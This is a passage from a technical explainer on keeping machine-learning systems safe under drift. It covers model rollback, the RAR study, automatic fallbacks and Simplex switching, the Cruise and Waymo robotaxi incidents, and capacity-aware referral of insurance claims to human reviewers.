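Preprocessing turns a claim into the model's numerical inputs. Suppose the earlier version measured each sum by its distance from an average of €1,500, in units of €1,000, and the new release uses an average of €1,800 and units of €1,200. If a rollback restores the earlier weights but keeps the new preprocessing, a €3,000 claim becomes (3,000 − 1,800) ÷ 1,200 = 1.0. On the earlier scale, 1.0 means €1,500 + €1,000, so the model processes the claim as if it were for €2,500. This doesn't cause a crash, and 1.0 looks like a normal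 input.

Keeping the newer version's threshold after a rollback causes a different error. Suppose an insurer paid any claim that the earlier version gave at least a 0.80 chance of being valid, then raised the threshold to 0.90 because the newer version was overconfident. If the insurer restores the earlier version but leaves the threshold at 0.90, it will refuse every claim scored between 0.80 and 0.90, including many that it used to pay correctly.

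The monitor also needs its old settings. The restored version errs on 5% of decisions in an unchanged world, so the audit finds 2.5 errors on an average day instead of two. With the reference value left at 3.27 and the threshold at 6, the guaranteed minimum average gap between false alarms falls from 244 days to about 22. For a monitor that has to distinguish 2.5 errors a day from six, the reference value should be

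(6 − 2.5) ÷ ln(6 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 4.0

This brings the guaranteed gap back up to 191 days. Engineers who forget this change may take a false alarm to mean that a successful rollback has failed.

Data formats are the hardest to restore, because other programs may depend on them. If code 7 used to mean storm damage and now means flood damage, the restored model will assess floods as storms. The insurer cannot change the code back while its website and call centre are using the new one, so it needs a small program that translates new codes into old ones for the restored model. Engineers have to test with live claims as well as stored inputs, because the stored inputs use the old codes and will not reveal this fault.

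Knight Capital, the trading firm that nearly exhausted its capital in 45 minutes, made its situation worse with a partial rollback. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the trouble to a yes-or-no flag attached to orders. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that gave the flag a different meaning, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers.

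On 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. The SEC puts the loss at over $460 million, while Srivastava and Sah give $440 million.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old code, but new orders still carried the flag with its new meaning, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC's loss figure covers the whole episode and does not show how much of the loss the removal caused.

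Knight had no procedure for halting its order router when it misbehaved. Its staff also missed a warning in the 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg that its systems sent them before the market opened. When a system does expensive and irreversible damage every minute, operators should stop it before deciding which version to restore. Knight could have done this because an order router can stop sending orders, whereas the tank's operators would have to put another controller in charge.

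### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the most detailed test of rollback rules, using their system Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR). Before retraining, RAR requires a 5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, as well as the drift alarm and the answers described earlier. Detectors react late, so the model may already be making extra errors on the cases just before an alarm. RAR therefore measures the model's earlier accuracy on a set of cases that ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift.

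Each retrained model then goes through a canary in two stages. In the first, it handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have answers. In the second, it handles every case until another 600 have answers, while the old model runs in shadow. RAR rolls back during either stage if:

- the new model is more than 3 percentage points less accurate than the old one
- the new model is less accurate than always guessing the most common answer
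- the data feed stays corrupt over several consecutive checks
- the answers take too long to arrive

A new model that passes both stages must still beat the old one by a small margin. RAR requires a McNemar score of at least 1, which two equally good models would produce about 16% of the time. If the new model scores lower, RAR keeps the old one.

After a rollback, RAR stops retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the data were corrupt, the hold lasts up to 5,000 cases, because retraining on a broken feed would build the fault into the next model. It ends early only if 200 consecutive checks find clean data. If the cause was poor performance, the hold lasts 1,500 cases, but RAR can end it early if accuracy drops severely, enough answers are available and the data are clean. A single fixed hold would have to be long enough for a broken feed, and would then prevent RAR from responding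 to real drift.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams. Eight were real, with tasks such as predicting flight delays, electricity prices and types of forest. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real streams. They compared RAR with six simpler policies:

- do nothing
- retrain every 2,700 cases
- retrain after every drift alarm and use the new model at once
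- retrain after every drift alarm, but put the new model through the canary
- raise alerts without ever changing the model
- retrain after a drift alarm if the expected gain exceeds the cost

Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. With the base penalties, one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, a rollback a fifth as much, and an alert a twentieth as much.

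### Results for and against the canary

RAR did badly at the base cost. It never beat all four non-trivial baselines on the same stream. (These exclude the alerts-only policy, which can never do better than doing nothing, and the cost-aware policy, which the researchers tested separately.) Retraining on a schedule or after every alarm came first or tied for first on every stream. When the researchers removed the canary from RAR, its score rose on 11 of the 13 streams. The table converts some of the results into net correct predictions per 100 cases.

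| Stream | RAR compared with retraining after every alarm | RAR compared with RAR without the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt changes | +0.8 | −3.3 |
| Electricity prices, corruption then drift | +0.5 | −3.6 |
| Forest types | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| Flight delays | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Weather, recurring changes | −1.7 | +1.6 |
| Poker hands, almost no drift | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RAR rolls back only during a canary, so removing the canary also removes rollback, and the last column shows their combined effect. The canary and rollback probably lowered the score by rejecting models that would have helped. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 61 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retraining was worthwhile because it had so little downside. A few hundred trial cases may also be unrepresentative of the next 10,000, however precisely the canary measures them.

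The canary did not reliably limit temporary falls in accuracy either. Adding it to the policy that retrains after every alarm made the largest fall smaller on only six of the 13 streams.

Rollback also failed the test designed to show its value. The researchers subtly corrupted the flight data so that the fault would get past RAR's checks on the feed and into the retrained models. RAR rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but in every run it was less accurate than retraining after every alarm, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. This may be partly because RAR retrains as soon as 70% of the answers are in, so its new models learn from fewer cases.

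RAR beat all three of doing nothing, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining on four streams, but only if a retraining cost at least as much as 41, 146, 162 or 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. At the insurer's €400 per error, that is between €16,400 and €94,800. An insurer that has to validate every new model by hand could plausibly spend that much. Above an upper limit, which also varied by stream, doing nothing beat RAR. The cost-aware policy was harder to beat. It did better than RAR on ten of the 13 streams when a retraining cost as much as ten errors or fewer, but when a retraining cost as much as 100 errors, RAR led on five.

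RAR also retrained less often before any real drift had begun. On the streams with added drift or corruption, it retrained this early an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrains after every alarm. These early retrainings were not all mistakes, since the underlying data contained some drift of their own.

The planned test of the separate holds showed no benefit, because an unrelated rollback upset its timing. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a new stream in which corruption ended shortly before real drift began. RAR's hold ended 146 cases before the drift, while a fixed hold of 5,000 cases lasted through it. RAR was correct on 67.0% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the version with the fixed hold. Separate holds can therefore help, but the size of the gain depends on a stream designed to produce it. If the drift had begun 200 cases earlier, both versions would still have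 been on hold when it started.

The evidence has other limits. Twelve of the 13 streams come from five original datasets, and the 30 runs on each differ only in which cases the canary sends to the new model. The scoring also counts every error equally. An insurer worried about a rare €3.6 million fraud might still want a canary, because the first stage sends only a fifth of its claims to the new model.

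RAR's rollback also differs from the one the insurer is considering. RAR discards a newly retrained model that is still on trial and returns to the previous one, whereas the insurer would replace a long-serving stale model with an even older one. The study did not test that case, so its result on 11 of 13 streams is evidence about putting new models through a canary, and only weak evidence about emergency rollbacks.

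RAR's rollback is risky because it restores the model whose falling accuracy led to the retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in credit, health care and fraud detection this can silently bring back a model with known faults, and they recommend keeping a person in the escalation path.

### Rollback under simulated drift

*Governed Capability Evolution* tests rollback after an upgrade is in full use. Qin and colleagues simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects using skills that can be upgraded separately. After activating an upgraded skill, they disturbed the simulation and used a monitor to determine when to return to the previous version. They counted a rollback as successful if it restored a safe, working state.

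| Disturbance | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 78.3% |
| Changed distribution of objects | 80.0% |
| Delayed movements | 81.7% |
| All three together | 78.3% |
| Overall | 79.6% |

About 49 of the 240 rollback attempts failed (48 attempts in each of five repetitions). Rollback therefore worked about four times in five, even though these disturbances are changes in the world, which an earlier version has no obvious advantage in handling. One possible reason is that the earlier skills worked better under disturbances than the upgraded ones did. But the success rate does not measure how often the robot would have recovered if it had kept the upgraded skill, and it leaves out cases in which the monitor never triggered a rollback.

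Preparation before an upgrade seems to matter. Qin and colleagues estimate that the success rate would fall to 58.3% if the system didn't check before installing an upgrade that it could still recover afterwards, and to 52.1% if it didn't monitor itself after the upgrade. They calculated these figures from records of the full system instead of running every reduced version, though they report that re-running two of them gave results within 2 percentage points.

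Rollback is also easier in the simulation than it would be in a factory, because the simulation can restore the arm's state instantly, whereas a real arm might be pressing against an object when its software changes. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a small trial on a real robot. The water tank has the same problem. If a faulty controller has let the level fall to 10%, restoring the earlier version does not bring the water back, and a controller that works well at normal levels may never have operated with a nearly empty tank.

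Rollback also depends on a person or program noticing that the new version is worse. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues deliberately introduced 12 faulty updates into another simulated robot. A test before release stopped all 12, though the researchers say its calibration almost guaranteed that result, and it also rejected 22.5% of sound updates. A detector that watched for falling performance after release caught nine of the 12. The three it missed were all the faulty updates in one repetition of the experiment.

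## Building an automatic fallback

A rollback leaves a learned model making the decisions, and sometimes no earlier version is worth restoring. A fallback can take over within a second, before anyone knows what went wrong, but only if engineers have already built and tested it.

SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends a cascade. If the main model can't give a reliable answer, the case passes to a simpler model, then to a fixed rule and finally to a person. Ordinary software makes these choices, so engineers can check them. It looks for low confidence, an unfamiliar input or an impossible output. A stale model may show none of these signs, so the insurer still needs its audit triggers.

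| Fallback | What it needs | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A few reliable inputs and a known error rate | Accuracy on unusual cases | Its limits go out of date, or fraudsters learn them |
| Simpler model | Its own monitoring, and preferably its own training data | Some accuracy | It goes stale along with the main model |
| Last safe setting | A process that changes slowly | Any response to new conditions | Conditions change and the setting becomes unsafe |
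| Verified backup controller | A correct description of the equipment and enough time to act | Speed and efficiency | The description is wrong, or the switch comes too late |
| Controlled stop | A condition in which the system can wait | All service | Stopping is dangerous, or waiting cases pile up |

The fixed rule and the simpler model suit different faults. Suppose the insurer has a simpler model trained on the same old claims but with fewer inputs. It normally errs on 5% of decisions, and on 9% once fraudsters change their methods. If a bad release has damaged only the main model, the simpler model's errors cost €20,000 a day and the rule's cost €28,000. If fraudsters have changed their methods, the simpler model's errors cost €36,000 a day, so the rule is better. Rules also go out of date. If a rule pays any documented repair under €1,000 and prices rise by 10%, a repair that used to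 cost €950 will cost €1,045 and no longer qualify.

Keeping the last safe setting works if little changes in the meantime. An insurer that pays monthly sickness benefits could continue the last approved amounts for a few weeks. An aircraft can follow the last flight path that its software checked, provided the path ends in a pattern the aircraft can keep flying, such as a circle in clear air (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

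According to Microsoft's design guidance, any fallback may start too late or be unable to fix the problem that triggered it.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is a way to switch to a fallback in time. It has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which of them controls the equipment. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the result as a system with the safety of the backup and the features of the complex controller.

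In a simple example, a fast but unreliable program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the items are all there and in order. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

A controller can't redo a physical action in this way, so it has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states in which a system is within a safety limit and states from which it can stay within that limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't brake in time. A car at speed v that can brake at rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres, so the backup has to start braking at least 40 metres from the wall.

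Runtime assurance is the broader term for designs that supervise an untrusted controller in this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, still uses Simplex as its basis for supervising learned controllers. The switch does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so the controller can even be a person.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of Auto GCAS, which stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This ranking helped pilots accept the system, and one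 pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

Simplex is harder to apply to insurance claims. No quick check can prove that an invoice is honest, and payments have no equivalent of a braking distance to show when the fallback must take over. The insurer has to rely on audits, which can't guarantee that any single claim is honest. A spending cap comes closest to a Simplex switch, because a program can check before each payment that the total to one garage will stay below a limit.

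### The switching level for a tank

The town's water tank changes over hours, so consider a much smaller tank at a treatment works. It overflows at 800 mm, the water rises by at most 5 mm per second, the valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the switch checks the level every second. The backup must start closing the valve by

limit − fastest rise × (closing time + time between checks) = 800 − 5 × (10 + 1) = 745 mm

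The extra second matters because the level may be just below 745 mm at one check and almost 750 mm at the next. The water can then rise at most another 50 mm while the valve closes, which brings it to the limit. This calculation assumes full inflow until the valve has shut. The real peak will usually be lower, but engineers should not rely on this because some valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly closed.

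Suppose the residuals now show that the water can rise by 6 mm per second. With the old switching level, it could reach 745 + 6 × 11 = 811 mm and overflow. The new switching level is 800 − 6 × 11 = 734 mm. Even this may be too high, because 6 mm per second is only the fastest rise observed so far. Engineers should find the cause, such as a new pump, and recalculate the level from the maximum flow the pump and pipe can deliver. The system can safely lower the switching level automatically, but raising it should require a person's approval.

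A stale model must not set this limit, because the error that makes it open the valve too far would also delay the switch. Suppose the model predicts that demand will always remove enough water to keep the rise below 2 mm per second. The switching level would then be 800 − 22 = 778 mm. If demand stopped and the water rose by 5 mm per second, the level would reach 833 mm. The calculation should assume full inflow and no demand, and use the closing time engineers have measured on the valve itself.

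The switching level also needs a margin for measurement error. If the level sensor can read 10 mm too low, the switching level falls from 734 to 724 mm.

The backup also has to stop the tank from running dry, so it must be able to open the valve as well as close it. If the minimum level is 100 mm and the water falls by at most 3 mm per second, the backup must start opening the valve by the time the level drops to 100 + 3 × 11 = 133 mm. This works only if the inflow can exceed demand and meets demand while the valve is opening.

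The learned controller should not regain control of the valve as soon as the level drops below 734 mm. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of hysteresis for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. An instability index is zero when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is sure to recover. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control only once the index falls below 0.1.

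### A learned controller with a switch

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested a Simplex switch on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. Both backups used a simple rule that steers towards a point further along the path, one with a target speed of 1 metre per second and the other with a target speed of 1.5.

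Before the robot drove, the researchers divided possible bends into ranges. For each range, they calculated the positions and headings from which each backup could return to the path without straying more than 1 metre. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During a drive, the switch runs every 0.05 seconds and predicts where the network's command will take the robot. If either backup could recover from there, the robot follows the command. If neither could, the backup that passed the previous check takes over until the robot is close to the path again.

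The look-ahead the switch needed depended on how realistic the test was. The researchers first used a simulation with the same simplified equations as their calculations, and reversed the steering for three seconds in each run. Looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, and the robot stayed within 0.98 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs. In a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres with the same look-ahead. They then injected faults while the real robot drove in circles. The table totals the results for three bends and three choices of backup.

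| Look-ahead | Times the backup took over | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real equipment differs significantly from the model. This happened with the robot, which needed a look-ahead about 15 times longer than the equations suggested. All three breaches at 0.5 seconds occurred when both backups were available, and the researchers traced them to the switch going straight to the faster backup. A second backup can therefore add risk. If the 70 takeovers without a breach were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a breach is still about 4%.

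These tests injected faults into a conventional controller. For the neural network, the researchers set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds and drove an urban test track three times. The largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 metres. The backup took over three times in total, for 1.05 seconds at most. These figures exclude activations at the start and end of the track that the researchers attributed to jumps in the data.

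This is weak evidence that the switch prevented harm, because the researchers did no runs without it and the network might have stayed within the limit on its own. Three runs without a breach are also compatible with a breach rate of up to 63% per run. The researchers didn't test a network that had gone stale either. The study is more convincing on computing time, since the switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision.

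Nesti and colleagues tested neural networks on their pendulum and on a rover driving along a corridor. The network ran in a separate compartment of the computer with no direct access to the motors, so a crash or cyberattack there would not disable the backup. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within the 0.1 seconds between sensor readings. When the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack, the backup slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course. These demonstrations also had no comparison group.

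A related design uses a filter to adjust unsafe commands instead of switching control to a backup. Jäger and colleagues rejected filters partly because they can make commands change rapidly back and forth near a safety limit. But Hobbs and colleagues associate that problem with switching, and say that filters give smoother control. An operator choosing between the two designs should probably test both on the actual equipment.

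### Causes that disable both the model and the fallback

The rover's network and its backup both used distances from the same laser scanner. Running them in separate compartments protected the backup from software failures, but both would have let the rover drive on if the scanner had wrongly shown a clear corridor.

A fallback loses much of its benefit if even a small share of failures have causes that disable both it and the model. Suppose the model and the fallback each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together on about one day in 925, or about 11 times as often.

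The insurer's fixed rule has the same weakness if it reads the model's data feed. Suppose the rule errs on 20% of claims when the feed is corrupt, and on 7% otherwise. If a share s of genuine alarms comes from the feed, the rule's average error rate after an alarm is

7% × (1 − s) + 20% × s = 7% + 13% × s

The rule's average error rate reaches the stale model's 10% when s is 3/13, or about 23%. Above that, switching to the rule after every genuine alarm produces more errors on average than leaving the model in charge. If the rule had a separate feed, its error rate would stay at 7%.

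*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a second copy of a model can share the original's design faults, so a fallback should use a different method or a different kind of sensor. The paper adds that safety standards prohibit the trusted part of a system from using information from an unverifiable learned component.

Bansal and colleagues look for safe exceptions by mapping how programs depend on one another. A program is upstream of the learned component if the component depends on its output, downstream if it depends on the component's output, and independent if neither is true. For the insurer, the program that turns photographs into numbers is upstream of the model. A list of suspicious garages that the model updates is downstream, so a fixed rule that uses the list will inherit the model's errors. The register of paid-up policies is independent.

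In one design for automated cars, the safety layer uses lane positions from a learned lane detector to guard against errors by a learned obstacle detector. Neither detector depends on the other's output, but both may use the same sensors. The dependency map must therefore include sensors and data feeds as well as programs, or it may miss the most obvious shared cause of failure.

The insurer can check for shared causes in four ways:

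- **Trace the inputs.** Engineers follow every input of the rule back to its original source, and mark each feed, supplier and program that the model also uses.
- **Cut the feed.** In a test system, they disconnect or corrupt one feed at a time and record whether the model, the rule and the monitor still work.
- **Compare training data.** If the fallback is a simpler model, they check whether it learned from the same claims and the same reviewers' decisions, because it will have learned the same mistakes.
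- **Replay past failures.** They run the rule on claims from earlier periods when the model went wrong, and compare its error rate with the usual 7%.

The replay needs many claims. In 200 audited claims, a rule that errs on 7% makes 14 errors on average and one that errs on 10% makes 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 claims, the averages are 140 and 200, which the insurer can tell apart reliably.

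### Keeping an unused fallback working

A fallback can stop working unnoticed because nobody depends on it day to day. A supplier may change a data format, a password may expire, or the one engineer who understands the rule may leave. SE-ML treats fallback layers as production code and recommends giving them the same testing, version control and review as the main model. It also calls an untested fallback worse than none. That is probably too strong when having no fallback means an overflowing tank, but operators will take risks because they believe a fallback exists.

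Frequent tests reduce how long a fault stays hidden. Suppose the fixed rule breaks without warning once every two years on average, and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. The rule will be out of order about 21% of the time with one test a year, and about 2% of the time with monthly tests.

The insurer can run the rule in shadow mode on every claim, which will reveal crashes and missing inputs. It can also let the rule decide ten random claims a day. With a healthy model, this adds 0.3 errors and €120 in costs per day. Neither test shows whether payments and customer letters still work when the rule decides 1,000 claims a day. A four-hour drill in which the rule decides every claim would test this and cost about €2,000, if claims arrive evenly over the day.

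Engineers should also test the switch. At the tank, they can send it a false reading of 750 mm at a quiet time and confirm that the valve closes. They should also time the valve. If it now takes 14 seconds to close instead of 10, the switching level at a rise of 5 mm per second falls from 745 to 725 mm. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A test that checked only whether the pendulum stayed balanced would not have shown how little time was left.

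Between tests, the system should monitor its own fallback. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its readings are plausible. Without these checks, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed, which is reasonable with a pilot on board. A tank that nobody is watching needs another layer of protection, such as a float that shuts the valve mechanically.

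SE-ML also recommends recording every use of a fallback. If it takes over more often each month, the main model is probably drifting.

### When stopping is not safe

The obvious backup action for a vehicle is to stop. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design whose safety layer can respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. Stopping is often right for an obstacle ahead, but the Baidu outage in Wuhan showed the danger of stopping in traffic.

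A car's fallback is meant to end in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or pull over first, and the manoeuvre has its own risks. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car created a danger by moving again after it had stopped.

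That car belonged to the robotaxi company Cruise, which commissioned an outside investigation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) uses the investigators' findings to reconstruct the events. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian. The Cruise car then ran over her and stopped with her underneath. A split second later, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition.

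According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car began pulling over about 0.05 seconds after it stopped. It reached 7.7 miles an hour, dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and stopped with a rear tyre on her legs. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. A side camera showed part of her legs throughout, but the software did not detect that someone was trapped or that her body was making the wheel slip. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* notes that the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

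The pullover was a reasonable response to a side impact, but the car chose it on the basis of a single uncertain diagnosis. A safer design would compare the risks of moving and staying, and pull over only if

chance that someone is underneath × harm from dragging < chance of a second crash if the car stays × harm from that crash

If the two harms are equally serious and the chance of a second crash is one in 1,000, the car should move only if it estimates a probability above 99.9% that nobody is underneath. A classifier that only rates a side impact as more likely than a run-over doesn't meet that standard.

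Designers can build in this caution with an interlock, a condition that blocks an action even when the backup would normally take it. Auto GCAS, for example, does not activate during aerial refuelling. A car that has hit a person could stay still until a sensor under the car or a remote operator confirms that the space is clear. The Cruise car had begun requesting remote guidance but moved almost at once. An interlock also needs a time limit and a next step, because a car that waits indefinitely may be hit from behind.

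## Sending cases to people without overloading them

A car that stays still until a remote operator answers has to wait until one is free, and the insurer's referred cases have to wait for a reviewer in the same way. A single change in the world can make a model unsure about many cases at once, so requests for help tend to arrive together.

Suppose the insurer tightens its referral rule after an alarm, so that the model decides a claim only when its confidence is very high. Referrals rise from 100 to 300 a day, but the reviewers can decide only 200. The backlog grows by 100 claims a day until the refreshed model arrives on day 14 and referrals fall back to 100 a day.

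| Day | Backlog | Wait for a new referral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 700 | 3.5 days |
| 14 | 1,400 | 7 days |
| 21 | 700 | 3.5 days |
| 28 | 0 | None |

Clearing the backlog takes another 14 days because reviewers can handle only 100 claims a day beyond the normal load. Over the four weeks, 5,600 referred claims wait an average of 3.5 days each, or 19,600 claim-days in total. If reviewers take claims in order of arrival, an urgent claim, such as a burst pipe, waits as long as a minor one, such as a scratched door.

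### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, within hours instead of weeks. When a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could cross a junction with dark traffic lights, it waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, and reported no notable problems for the first few hours after traffic lights began failing around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

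According to Waymo, a surge of requests delayed its cars. The size of the effect is unclear because the company did not disclose the number of requests or the response times. It reported that 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than the surge, such as ordinary congestion.

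The delays also affected emergency services and public transport. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. According to a hearing summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge had slowed the hotline as well as the replies to cars.

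Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The surge in requests also can't have caused every obstruction, since firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge began. SFMTA warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

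Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This reduces requests to staff when many cars would otherwise send them at once. Whether the change is safe depends on how often staff used to correct the cars, and Waymo's answer to the commission doesn't include that figure.

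### Other fleet incidents in 2026

Help was also slow during the robotaxi outage in Wuhan in March 2026, though that outage probably had a different cause, the loss of contact with remote servers. According to the Los Angeles Times, one passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. 凤凰网科技 reports that another passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived. It also reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a failure of remote assistance by themselves.

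Two other Waymo failures are weaker evidence about overloaded staff than the December power cut, because the reports on them don't describe a surge of requests. Gridlock stranded Waymo cars on 4 July, and *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) links that failure to batteries. At least five Waymo cars got stuck during a flood in San Francisco on 18 November. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that remote staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move one car to the right-hand lane.

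### The cost of one more referral

A fixed referral rule ignores how busy the reviewers are. Research on "learning to defer", the problem of choosing which cases a system should hand to a person, often does too. Wang and Rachev object that much of this work treats every review as an equal burden, although a review by a busy team also delays the cases queued behind it.

Other researchers have started to account for reviewers' capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also makes the penalty for a referral depend on the queue, and its system learns only from cases that reviewers have finished, so a long queue slows its learning too. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods with workload limits learn their rules from stored data. A referral rule learned this way can go stale like any other model.

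In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev add drift to the problem. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score between 0 and 1. The model's reliability switches at random between a normal state and one or more drift states. Letting the model decide a case costs more if the risk score is higher or drift is worse, and drift adds most to the cost of the riskiest cases. A fixed number of reviewers take a random time over each case, and longer waits cost more. When a case arrives, a controller uses its score, the queue and the drift state to decide whether to refer it to a reviewer. The aim is to minimise the expected cost of errors, reviews and waiting, with future costs discounted.

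The best rule is to refer a case if

c(s, θ) ≥ r + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

Here c(s, θ) is the expected cost of letting the model decide a case with score s in drift state θ, and r is the cost of one review. V(q, θ) is the lowest expected future cost when q cases are waiting or under review. The difference between the two V terms is the cost of making the queue one case longer, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity.

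The insurer can estimate this price once its refreshed model is in service. Suppose a review costs €20, each day a claim waits costs €10, and reviewers make no mistakes. If 100 normal referrals arrive each day and reviewers handle 200 claims a day, a backlog of 1,400 claims takes 14 days to clear. One extra claim makes the queue one claim longer for all 14 days, so it adds 14 claim-days of waiting. Half of this is the claim's own seven-day wait, and the other half is spread across the 1,400 claims that arrive behind it, each of which waits 1/200 of a day longer.

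| Backlog | Added waiting | Cost of review and waiting | Refer if the chance of error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 claim-days | €20 | 5% |
| 700 | 7 claim-days | €90 | 22.5% |
| 1,400 | 14 claim-days | €160 | 40% |

The last column is the cost divided by €400, the cost of a wrong decision. As the backlog grows, the insurer should let the model decide claims that would go to a person on a quiet day.

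Drift has two opposite effects on the threshold. It raises the chance of error at any given score, which is a reason to refer more cases. If that chance doubles at every score, a claim that the model rates at 11.25% actually has a 22.5% chance of error. But drift also means more referrals are coming, and each one will wait behind those already in the queue. On the first day of a 14-day drift with 300 referrals a day, referring one extra claim would lengthen the queue for 28 days and cost €300 in total. Referring it would be worthwhile only if its chance of error were at least 75%, even though the queue is still empty. A better policy would refer fewer claims on later days, which would lower this cost but not remove the effect of crowding.

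Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls as drift increases depends on assuming that the rise in risk outweighs the crowding. Under that assumption, a drift alarm should send more cases to people at any given queue length, but the threshold rises again as the queue grows.

### The capacity condition

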